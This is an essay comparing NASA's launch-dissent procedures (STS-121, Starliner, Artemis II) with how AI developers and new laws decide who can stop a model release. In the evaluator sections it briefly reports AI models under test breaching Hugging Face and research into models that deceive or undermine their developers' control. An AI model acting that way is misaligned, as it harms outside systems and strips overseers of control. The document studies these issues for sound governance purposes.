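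Two technical authorities, head of safety Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese, refused to concur at the flight readiness review, which ended on 17 June. The certificate had a printed line for each signatory that read "I concur with proceeding with this mission". The Los Angeles Times reports that both men crossed it out and wrote notes by hand. Scolese wrote that he remained no-go because NASA might lose the vehicle, but would not appeal because the space station could shelter the crew. O'Connor also wrote that he would not appeal, and that he concurred with proceeding now that Administrator Michael Griffin had accepted the risk.

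O'Connor admitted to reporters that his note looked contradictory. He thought the risk was "just barely" too high for the shuttle programme to accept by itself, but that the Administrator had the standing to accept it. He had voted no-go partly to make sure the decision reached Griffin. Scolese wanted the ramps repaired before the flight, but came to accept the launch because of the options for protecting the crew. Both men distinguished between losing the shuttle and losing the crew. If foam damaged the heat shield beyond repair, the astronauts could stay on the station until another shuttle or Russian Soyuz capsules brought them home.

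Griffin disagreed with the engineers' rating of the ramps. He also openly cited the schedule. NASA needed the shuttle to finish the station before the President's budget ended shuttle funding in 2010, and he argued that it could not do so without taking some risk with the vehicles. He insisted that he was not taking a comparable risk with the crew. This reasoning was weakest on the rescue shuttle, which would have launched with the same ramps. O'Connor agreed that sending it would be a hard decision, but he thought it would be easier to justify if the first flight behaved as predicted.

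Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later. The Administrator had overruled the objectors, but the process was much healthier than the one that led to the Challenger launch. The objectors had names and senior positions, the Administrator heard them in person, and within days NASA released the documents with their handwritten notes. Neither man gave up much by declining to appeal, because the Administrator is the last level of appeal and had already heard their objections.

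The certificate also shows that a technical authority can refuse one risk while accepting another. Similarly, a developer's head of safety could refuse to concur with a public release because of the risk of computer attacks, while agreeing that the safeguards against biological misuse were adequate. At another shuttle readiness review, O'Connor and Scolese were both "go", but the Johnson and Marshall space centres each recorded a dissent and asked for a quick redesign of the ramps, according to a briefing transcript on SpaceRef.

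### Starliner's launch, June 2024

SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule had been carrying crews to the space station since 2020. Boeing's Starliner had made two test flights without a crew, in 2019 and 2022, and thrusters had failed on both. On 5 June 2024, Starliner launched with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams for a planned stay of one to two weeks. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and Wilmore could no longer fully control it. He later said he had doubted that they could get back to Earth (Berger, 2026, *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*). Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked.

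NASA chartered an independent team in February 2025 to investigate the flight. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that the team's evidence on organisational problems came from 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers. NASA released the team's report of more than 300 pages on 19 February 2026, with many technical details blacked out.

The investigators identified three root causes. NASA had supervised Boeing too lightly to know the capsule well. Boeing's design let thrusters run outside the conditions it had qualified them for. And the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office that managed the contract, wanted two working capsules so much that it accepted more risk. Before the crewed flight, NASA accepted the thruster risk without settling whether the thrusters could take the heat, which the investigators believed misrepresented how severe the problem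 was.

Schedule pressure had built up over years. The Space Review reports that in the five years before the launch, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) blamed the programme's more than 30 scheduled attempts for "decision fatigue". Repeated short delays probably harm safety work more than one long delay, because a team that expects to launch within weeks has little reason to start a test that takes months, even if the launch turns out to be years away.

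Isaacman's letter mentions no official who refused to concur in the launch. Witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. It is also unclear who accepted some of the risks. The crew module's thrusters did not meet NASA's requirement for surviving failures, and NASA waived the requirement. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that the panel could not work out how NASA reached this decision, apparently without the flight or test data to justify it.

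### The decision to bring Starliner back empty

While the capsule was docked, NASA had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should return in it. The programme's managers said at first that they would. Steve Stich, who led the Commercial Crew Program, told reporters on 18 June that he saw no scenario in which Starliner could not bring them back, according to SpaceNews. Wilmore told reporters in July that he was "absolutely confident". But other parts of NASA disagreed with the plan, a member of the safety panel later said (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). In August, after ground tests of a similar thruster had increased its doubts, NASA acknowledged that it might send the crew home on a Crew Dragon instead.

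NASA (2024) had said that it would hear and reconcile any formal dissents at an agency-level review. Ken Bowersox, the associate administrator for space operations, chaired that review on 24 August. He polled the technical authorities, four centre directors, the astronauts' flight operations office and the Commercial Crew Program, and all of them chose to return Boeing's capsule without its crew. Wayne Hale, who had retired from NASA, told SpacePolicyOnline (2024) that the unanimity surprised him a little. Boeing still believed that the capsule could carry the crew safely, but said it would support either choice.

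NASA (2024) attributed the decision to uncertainty and a "lack of expert concurrence". The objectors prevailed without having to prove that the thrusters would fail. A unanimous poll can hide how close a decision was. Bowersox and Stich both called this one very close, SpaceNews reported, and Bowersox had changed his mind only in the last week.

Starliner landed safely in September without its crew. Another thruster failed on the way down, this time in the crew module, leaving only one to control the same axis. The investigators found that if that one had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. The safety panel took the failure as confirmation that NASA had decided wisely.

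### How NASA reached that decision

The panel admired both the process and the outcome. Its members had sat in on readiness reviews, and their January 2025 report praised NASA's commitment to safety. In February 2026, NASA published the investigators' account of the same summer, which was very different from the panel's.

| | Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, January 2025 | Investigators, published February 2026 |
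|---|---|---|
| Dissent | Technical authorities had an appropriate voice | Optimistic presentations came across as lobbying and discouraged dissent |
| Burden of proof | NASA demanded proof that a crewed return was safe | Some staff felt that they had to prove it was unsafe |
| Senior leaders | The Administrator and his deputies stayed closely involved | Leaders did too little to refocus the teams on safety |

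In the interviews, one person compared opposing the programme's position to "pushing a rock uphill", The Space Review reports. Others remembered yelling in meetings. Staff berated safety engineers on muted microphones, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). NASA had a written procedure for formal dissent. Even so, one official complained that the teams had no clear path for resolving conflict, according to The Independent's *Spacecraft that left astronauts stranded in space was one of Nasa's worst*.

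Some of the problems were more mundane, but they could leave engineers tired and short of data, and so easier to outargue even in a calm meeting. Technical teams lacked time to analyse data between meetings. The managers published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that would decide how the crew came home. Scientific American reports that staff outside Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program felt particularly excluded, and that people raised concerns about access to data.

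Both accounts may be partly true. The panel's members saw formal reviews, where people tend to behave well and the technical authorities did speak, while the investigators asked people about the weeks of meetings between those reviews. But the panel has since moved towards the investigators' view. In December 2025, panel member Charlie Precourt said that many of those involved had seen their task as showing that Starliner was safe for the crew. He thought NASA should have treated it as no-go until somebody showed how to prevent the failures from recurring. Outside observers who attend only the final meeting at an AI developer could be reassured just as easily.

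The interviews have limits too. People spoke anonymously and after the event, and the most quotable remarks reached the press. Jared Isaacman, who released the report as Administrator, was criticising his predecessors and had twice flown on Crew Dragon, Starliner's rival. But the investigators finished in November 2025, before he took office, and their account of muddled authority agrees with the panel's. The panel had already noticed confusion in January 2025 between a Boeing-led team that assessed the data and a NASA board that wanted more analysis.

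### The late mishap classification and the 61 recommendations

NASA could have cleared up some of that confusion by declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call", a label for serious near misses, soon after docking. Clark explains that either declaration would have put NASA's safety office in charge of the investigation. It would also have created an official record for later programmes. NASA declared neither, and Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation influenced that choice. He also wrote that the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself.

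On 19 February 2026, Isaacman classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), the category covers losses of $2 million or more, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight, and the cost of this flight was about $200 million, 100 times that threshold. The losses of Challenger and Columbia were also Type A mishaps, but Isaacman warned against treating them as comparable. He blamed several levels of NASA for the leadership failures, up to and including the Administrator at the time.

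The delay of some 20 months matters because the managers deciding whether to call the event a mishap wanted Starliner to succeed, and they could avoid an independent investigation by not calling it one. The mandatory declaration that the safety panel wants would remove that choice if it had a clear trigger, such as a fixed cost or any loss of control with a crew aboard. AI developers could adopt the same rule for their own incidents.

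The investigators made 61 recommendations, including the Type A classification. NASASpaceflight (2026) divides them into technical fixes, organisational reforms and cultural changes. The technical fixes deal with the thruster failures, the helium leaks and the capsule's ability to leave orbit safely after a fault. Isaacman promised NASA would fly no more crews on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes, fully qualified the propulsion system and carried out the appropriate recommendations. Boeing accepted the report without public argument and said it had already made substantial progress on the hardware and its culture.

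Kent Rominger of the safety panel said that by June 2026 NASA had changed leaders and rewritten the roles of those who run a mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*. NASA and Boeing had resolved 22 of the 28 anomalies from the flight but had no date for the next flight. Rominger said the panel was still watching the culture. It is much harder to check whether a safety engineer can now speak in a meeting without being abused than to check new role descriptions.

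### The dispute over Orion's heat shield

The critics of the Artemis II heat shield had no vote on whether to launch. The best known was Charles Camarda, a heat-shield specialist and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia. He had left NASA, so he made his case publicly and appealed directly to the agency's leaders. Camarda considered the damage to the Orion capsule's shield on the uncrewed Artemis I flight a failure. According to Scientific American, another critic, Ed Pope, objected that NASA had not changed the shield's material or flown it again without a crew.

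NASA replied that it had found the cause. Gas had built up inside the shield's outer material, which was not porous enough to let it escape, and the pressure had cracked the material and broken pieces off. According to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, Paul Hill, who had reviewed the work for NASA, said his team was convinced that engineers had reproduced the cracking in ground tests. The changed return path was meant to reduce the heating that had caused the cracking. Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, told National Geographic that some material might still come off, but less than on Artemis I (*Artemis II's last test*). *Moon Monday #257* reports that engineers also studied what would happen if large pieces came away completely.

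Soon after he became Administrator, Isaacman took up the question and invited Camarda to a meeting at headquarters on 8 January 2026, along with engineers and two reporters. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda writes that he expected a technical discussion, but that Isaacman opened by saying the decision to fly was final, and that he had no chance to present his position. If so, the meeting was not an appeal, though it may have explained the decision well. Some doubters did change their minds. The former astronaut Danny Olivas, who served on an independent review team, had called the shield "deviant" but supported NASA's plan after deeper analysis, according to New Space Economy.

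The crew splashed down safely on 10 April. Photographs of a white area on the capsule soon led people to claim online that the heat shield had failed, but NASA disputed this (WRTV, *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online*, 2026).

The safe return did little to settle the original argument, because even the critics had thought it likely. Pope had told Scientific American that the mission would probably end well, but he objected because he thought the chance of disaster, though small, was too high for a crew.

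### How much a safe flight proves

When officials overrule an objection and the flight ends safely, they learn almost nothing about whether they were right to overrule it. Suppose that before the flight, two estimates of the risk of disaster seem equally likely to be correct, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The chance of a safe flight is 99% under the first estimate and 99.9% under the second. After a safe flight, the probability that the higher estimate is right therefore falls only from 50% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.999), or 49.8%.

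A long run of safe flights is stronger evidence for the lower risk, but that evidence accumulates slowly. The chance of 100 safe flights in a row is about 37% at the higher risk and 90% at the lower, so such a run reduces the probability of the higher risk to about 29%. Getting it below 5% would take 326 safe flights in a row, and the shuttle flew only 135 times. A disaster on the first flight would raise the probability of the higher risk to 91%.

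Griffin's decision on STS-121 looks good partly because the shuttle then flew 20 more times without another loss. On the same starting assumptions, those 21 safe flights would reduce the probability of the higher risk only to about 45%. Even that figure is right only if the risk stayed constant, and NASA later redesigned the ramps. Starliner's safe landing likewise does not show that NASA was wrong to side with the objectors and keep the crew off it, because a capsule with a 5% chance of killing its crew would land safely 19 times in 20.

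Officials should judge a decision to overrule an objection mainly by the reasons they recorded before the flight and the condition of the hardware afterwards. Griffin's reasons can still be examined, and some hold up better than others. The written reasons for launching Challenger omitted the most important disagreement.

Nobody can use these five cases to estimate how often NASA's objectors are right, or how many accidents its technical authorities have prevented, because disputes are more likely to be studied if they end badly or become public. Challenger and Columbia became cases because crews died, and Starliner because thrusters failed. STS-121 and Artemis II are less extreme, but their disputes became public. Suppose that NASA overruled 1,000 objections, each to a flight with a 1% risk of disaster. About ten flights would end in disaster, and investigators would study all of them. If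 reporters also wrote up five of the 990 safe flights, a reader would find 15 cases and conclude that objectors are right two-thirds of the time.

These cases are also a weak comparison of NASA before and after its reforms. Objections reached the top of the agency in 2006 and 2024 but not in 1986, but by then two accidents had made everyone more alert. NASA also had a refuge for the crew both times, which made it easier to take an objection seriously. Still, having an easy alternative is not enough to make managers heed an objection. In 1986 they could have waited for warmer weather, but they launched anyway.

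One well-documented case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail in a particular way, such as when a contractor drops its objection to please a customer, an engineer leaves an email unsent or a programme avoids the word "mishap". Most of the cases missing from the public record are probably ones in which managers accepted the objection, the launch slipped, someone fixed the part and no reporter noticed. NASA's own files of polls and dissents must contain some of them. An AI developer could log every serious objection to a release from the start, whether or not it prevailed, which would give it better evidence to learn from than its failures alone.

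## AI developers' rules on who can stop a release

NASA's technical authorities can delay a launch because a written rule requires their agreement. The closest equivalent to that rule at an AI developer is the safety framework, which the company writes for itself. Developers differ in how many people must agree to a release, but they mostly leave the final decision to their own executives, whose companies will profit from the release.

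### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and gives the decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is a member of staff who interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The policy does not require the officer to be independent of the business or specify who can dismiss the officer.

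The policy's main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In-house experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They approve the report before sending it, with the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. At least 200 employees also receive the full text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of one risk assessment, and Claude is the family of models being assessed.

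Anthropic can publicly release a new model before the next Risk Report, but if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks. The policy sets no sequence of approvals for that analysis, so the main check on a release between reports is the officer's power to approve the release.

On a plain reading, the officer can therefore block a release by withholding approval. That is more power than NASA's chief engineer has, since the Administrator can overrule the chief engineer. But Anthropic has no written procedure for a deadlock between the two decision-makers, and if the chief executive can replace the officer, the veto may be weaker in practice.

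A Risk Report needs explicit approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. An executive who argues that a release is acceptable because rivals' models are already dangerous must therefore persuade people outside management. Since April 2026, the Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers.

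Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the report is about the officer, employees must also be able to send it to a board member. The board hears about all reports every quarter, and promptly about any that Anthropic has substantiated and that involve a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect reporters from retaliation. In March 2026 it also published a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which could help someone like Rodney Rocha, who never sent his email about Columbia.

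The promise these rules protect has become looser. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers do not.

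Anthropic can pause releases whenever it likes, even without an independent veto. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Under the company's policy, though, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide whether to resume.

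### OpenAI's advisers and its leadership

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more explicit about who is in charge. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives. It must try to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If the members disagree, the chair decides what the group recommends.

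The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a designee. Leadership accepts any remaining risk and makes what OpenAI calls the go/no-go decision. It also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and provides the resources for the work. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

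OpenAI allows leadership to go ahead with a release without the committee's recommendation. This keeps the committee from blocking a release by delaying forever without giving a reason. But OpenAI could have prevented that with a deadline. Under the current rule, leadership can proceed without first reading the committee's objections.

The framework requires a model at the "High" level of danger or above to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company had placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. But OpenAI's leadership, which these rules are meant to restrain, makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are good enough.

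The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership and can review decisions and demand information. The board can reverse a decision, which gives it real power over the chief executive. Unlike NASA's concurrence, this power stops a release only if the board learns of the problem in time and acts.

These rules may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after models it was testing breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Published a day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this.

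### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, for any model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. The company makes such a model generally available only after an appropriate governance body judges the safety case adequate. On paper, this is stronger than OpenAI's requirement because somebody has to approve. But the framework does not assign the decision to a named official or describe how a dissenter could appeal.

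xAI, now part of SpaceX, has thinner rules. Its August 2025 Risk Management Framework provides for "risk owners" for particular dangers but does not require a separate safety body to approve a release. It does set numerical limits. For example, in the company's tests, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted help with weapons or cyberattacks. Such a limit is a little like NASA's launch commit criteria, because anyone who has the result can see whether the company met it. However, the limit is only as good as the test, which the company chooses.

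The table sets these rules beside NASA's.

| | NASA | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays safety staff | Officials outside the programmes, with separate funds | The company, with no separate safety budget required | Leadership appoints the advisory group and funds the work | The company | The company |
| Whose agreement a release needs | Technical authorities, the people at risk and the responsible manager | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk is a major argument | The chief executive or a designee | A corporate governance body | No separate safety body |
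| How a dissenter appeals | Level by level, as far as the Administrator | By reporting a breach to the officer, another executive or, in some cases, a director | By raising a concern under company policy. The board can review decisions | No appeal procedure | No appeal procedure |
| What happens after an overrule | The official explains it to the objector and the chain above. NASA keeps a record but need not publish it | No rule on overrules. The board and Trust see internal criticism, and the public report justifies the risk | OpenAI records the group's advice and publishes its reasons for major releases, but need not publish the advice | No rule on overrules | No rule on overrules |

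The most important difference for ordinary employees is that NASA lets them formally dissent from a decision they think is wrong, even if everyone followed the rules, while Anthropic and OpenAI have procedures for reporting broken rules. Engineers at the two companies who think that a test was too easy, or that managers read too much into it, may have nothing to report, although disagreements of this kind preceded both shuttle accidents.

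### What the law requires inside the company

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer chooses what to promise, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

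This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it may also discourage companies from promising much. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California and EU requirements, covers responsibility for risk management in a few short paragraphs. For more detail on deployment decisions, it refers readers to the procedure that lets leadership decide without the advisory group.

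SB 53 is more demanding about whistleblowers. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. A product engineer who notices a danger gets less protection from this law, because assessing such risks is not part of the job.

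New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law on published frameworks and internal governance. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The original bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped that provision when they amended the law. The act does not specifically protect AI whistleblowers, who must rely on the state's general labour law.

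The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on how a company is organized. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must have its board or a similar body oversee severe risks, make senior executives responsible for managing them, and have someone such as a chief auditor check that work. It should give safety staff the independence and incentives to judge risks without bias. It must tell workers about its whistleblower policy every year, and must not retaliate against anyone who takes information about severe risks to the authorities. OpenAI has given the oversight role for Europe to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

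Signatories to the code must also judge the risks acceptable before going ahead, but they make that judgement themselves. None of these three sets of rules gives a safety official the power to stop a release by withholding agreement. A company could comply with all three even if its chief executive heard and overruled every objection.

### The terms for outside evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Developers also agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

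Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two further evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

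The first results showed how much the right to redact matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers could therefore learn that evidence was missing, but had to rely on METR's interpretation of it. Earlier that year, METR had assessed risks from AI systems in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing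 important to its conclusions.

OpenAI started more narrowly. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The delays are meant to give OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which it had asked for in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to defend if the finding is that OpenAI should not release a model, because OpenAI might release it before the finding is published.

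Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, with access limited to an agreed scope. The team will look for models that try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to test whether OpenAI's own evaluations detect behaviour such as deception.

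NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it fell short of the pledge, but he welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI was not required to do it.

Payment is a subtler problem, as Morton Thiokol's dependence on NASA showed before the Challenger launch. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it. For formal reviews of Risk Reports, its policy excludes groups whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but it does not rule out fees. METR has long had a policy against taking payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. An unpaid evaluator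 may still want to be invited back, and developers take part in these arrangements voluntarily.

Giving outside evaluators access throughout development is probably more useful than a final inspection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The Aerospace Corporation follows rockets from the design stage and reports to the Air Force before launch. Under Anthropic's procedure, by contrast, outside reviewers receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews earlier in future.

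None of the evaluators has a vote on a release. They can inform the public and embarrass the company, which may influence decisions in time. Amodei would like to make some of this compulsory, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

### Several vetoes or one decision-maker

If an official with a stake in the release can overrule every objection, one remedy is to give several people an independent veto. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer catches 70% of unsafe releases and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would together miss only 2.7% of unsafe releases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But they would block 27% of safe releases, because only 73% would get past all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

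Suppose that five of 100 proposed releases are unsafe. Going from one veto holder to three would stop about 1.4 more unsafe releases and 16 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about 12 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. The harm from an unsafe release of a model that could help start a pandemic would easily exceed that threshold.

The benefit of extra reviewers shrinks if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose the developer's tests miss the danger in 20% of unsafe releases, so no reviewer relying on them can catch it, and each reviewer catches 87.5% of the rest. One reviewer still catches 70% overall, but three now catch just under 80% instead of 97%. The two extra vetoes stop only about 0.5 more unsafe releases and still block 16 more safe ones. Here a developer would do better to pay for a separate set of tests than to add a third reviewer.

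The main objection to multiple vetoes is that they weaken accountability. If five people must agree, each may check less carefully because four others are also checking, and after a disaster each can blame the rest. People with a veto can also trade their agreement for something unrelated, or delay until a rival project gets the money. A chief executive who must sign a release alone has no co-signers to blame, and so has a strong reason to ask hard questions, provided that the consequences of a mistake would fall on the chief executive.

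An AI developer is less likely to meet that condition, because most of the harm from a bad release would fall on strangers, and the chief executive, unlike NASA's Administrator, may own shares that gain from a successful one. Having one accountable decision-maker is a good idea, but that person need not be the chief executive, and others could still have the power to stop the release while the decision is made. Anthropic's Trust would be better suited to disputed cases, because its members have no financial stake. At present, Anthropic needs the Trust's approval only when the company relies heavily on marginal risk.

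### One disputed release under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to the public in nine days. The model can help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, so the company has built filters to block such requests. Testers get past the filters in 6 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 for the previous model. The safety lead finds the safeguards inadequate. The head of product reasonably replies that the difference may be due to chance. If the two sets of filters were equally good, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 13% of the time.

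Under NASA's rules, the safety lead is a technical authority whom the product division neither appoints nor pays. The safety lead refuses to concur, and the head of product cannot accept the risk without that concurrence, so the release stops for now. They write down the facts they agree on (the 6, the 2 and the small number of attempts) and then their separate positions. This may settle the matter by showing that they disagree mainly about whether 50 attempts are enough, since the company could run 500 more. If they still disagree, they present the case together to the next level and, if necessary, to the chief executive, who stands in for NASA's Administrator. The chief executive can approve the release but must explain the decision to the safety lead. The decision goes on file, but the company doesn't have to make it public.

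Under Anthropic's rules, a safety lead who is also the Responsible Scaling Officer can decline to approve a release, and the policy includes no formal way for the chief executive to override that decision. If the safety lead is someone more junior, their objection is only advice, and the chief executive and the officer can approve the release despite it.

The junior safety lead can then file a report, but it has to identify a breach of the policy. Anthropic has promised to keep protections against this kind of weapon at least as strong as they have been, so the lead would argue that the new filters are weaker than the old ones. With 6 successes against 2 as the evidence, the company could investigate in good faith and find the report unsubstantiated. The board would still hear of the report in the next quarterly update, perhaps after the release. If the chief executive also argued that rivals'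 models were just as dangerous, and this was a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Trust would have to explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Under OpenAI's rules, the safety lead's finding goes into the safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group, because the model has reached the High level for biology. The group might ask for another 500 attempts, or suggest releasing the model only to selected customers. If it agrees with the safety lead, it recommends against a public release. The chief executive can still decide that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, accept the remaining risk and release the model on schedule. With nine days left, the chief executive could also decide before the group has finished.

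OpenAI would keep a record of its advisory group's reasoning, and employees could ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. The board's committee could review the decision and the board could reverse it, but neither would have to act before the release. OpenAI would publish its reasons for deploying the model but would not have to mention that the group had opposed it.

In California, the safety lead at either company could also go to the attorney general, because assessing such risks is part of the job. The law would protect a safety lead who had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken its published framework or created a specific and substantial danger. Six successful attempts out of 50 might not be enough to show either. More testing would help, but the company decides whether to run it.

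## Recorded disputes over safety at AI developers

Public records show who objected to launching the shuttle flight STS-121, what they wrote on the flight readiness certificate and who overruled them. AI developers rarely publish anything comparable. OpenAI came closest when it admitted releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. Outsiders learn about such disputes mostly from leaks, resignations, dismissals and company statements.

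Some disputes are more likely than others to become public through these channels. An engineer who persuades a manager to delay a release by a week has no reason to leak the disagreement, and one who gives up after a tense meeting may never mention it again. Contracts have also kept people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, and Anthropic used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. More of the known disputes involve OpenAI than Anthropic, but this may only be because more of OpenAI's former staff talk to reporters.

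### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve releases of their most capable models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, described the test publicly in 2024. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

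OpenAI's independent directors had also learned of the test by chance. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting and brought up the test, which the executives had not mentioned. It is not publicly known who authorised the test or whether anyone objected before it began.

Nobody asked the safety board to approve the test, and its members could not dissent from a test they did not know about, however well the rules protected them. NASA has less to fear here, since a rocket cannot launch quietly and the launch team would notice if there had been no readiness review. A company can release a model to users by changing a setting on its own servers. A developer could make approval as hard to skip as it is at NASA by building it into the software, so that no new model would run for outside users until the safety board had entered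 its consent. That would resemble the independent "key" to a launch that a task force proposed to NASA in 2002.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a great deal about what Claude Mythos Preview could do, but very little about how it decided in April 2026 to keep the model from the public. It did not name the people who made the decision or anyone who disagreed with it. Judging from the company's safety framework, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer probably made the decision.

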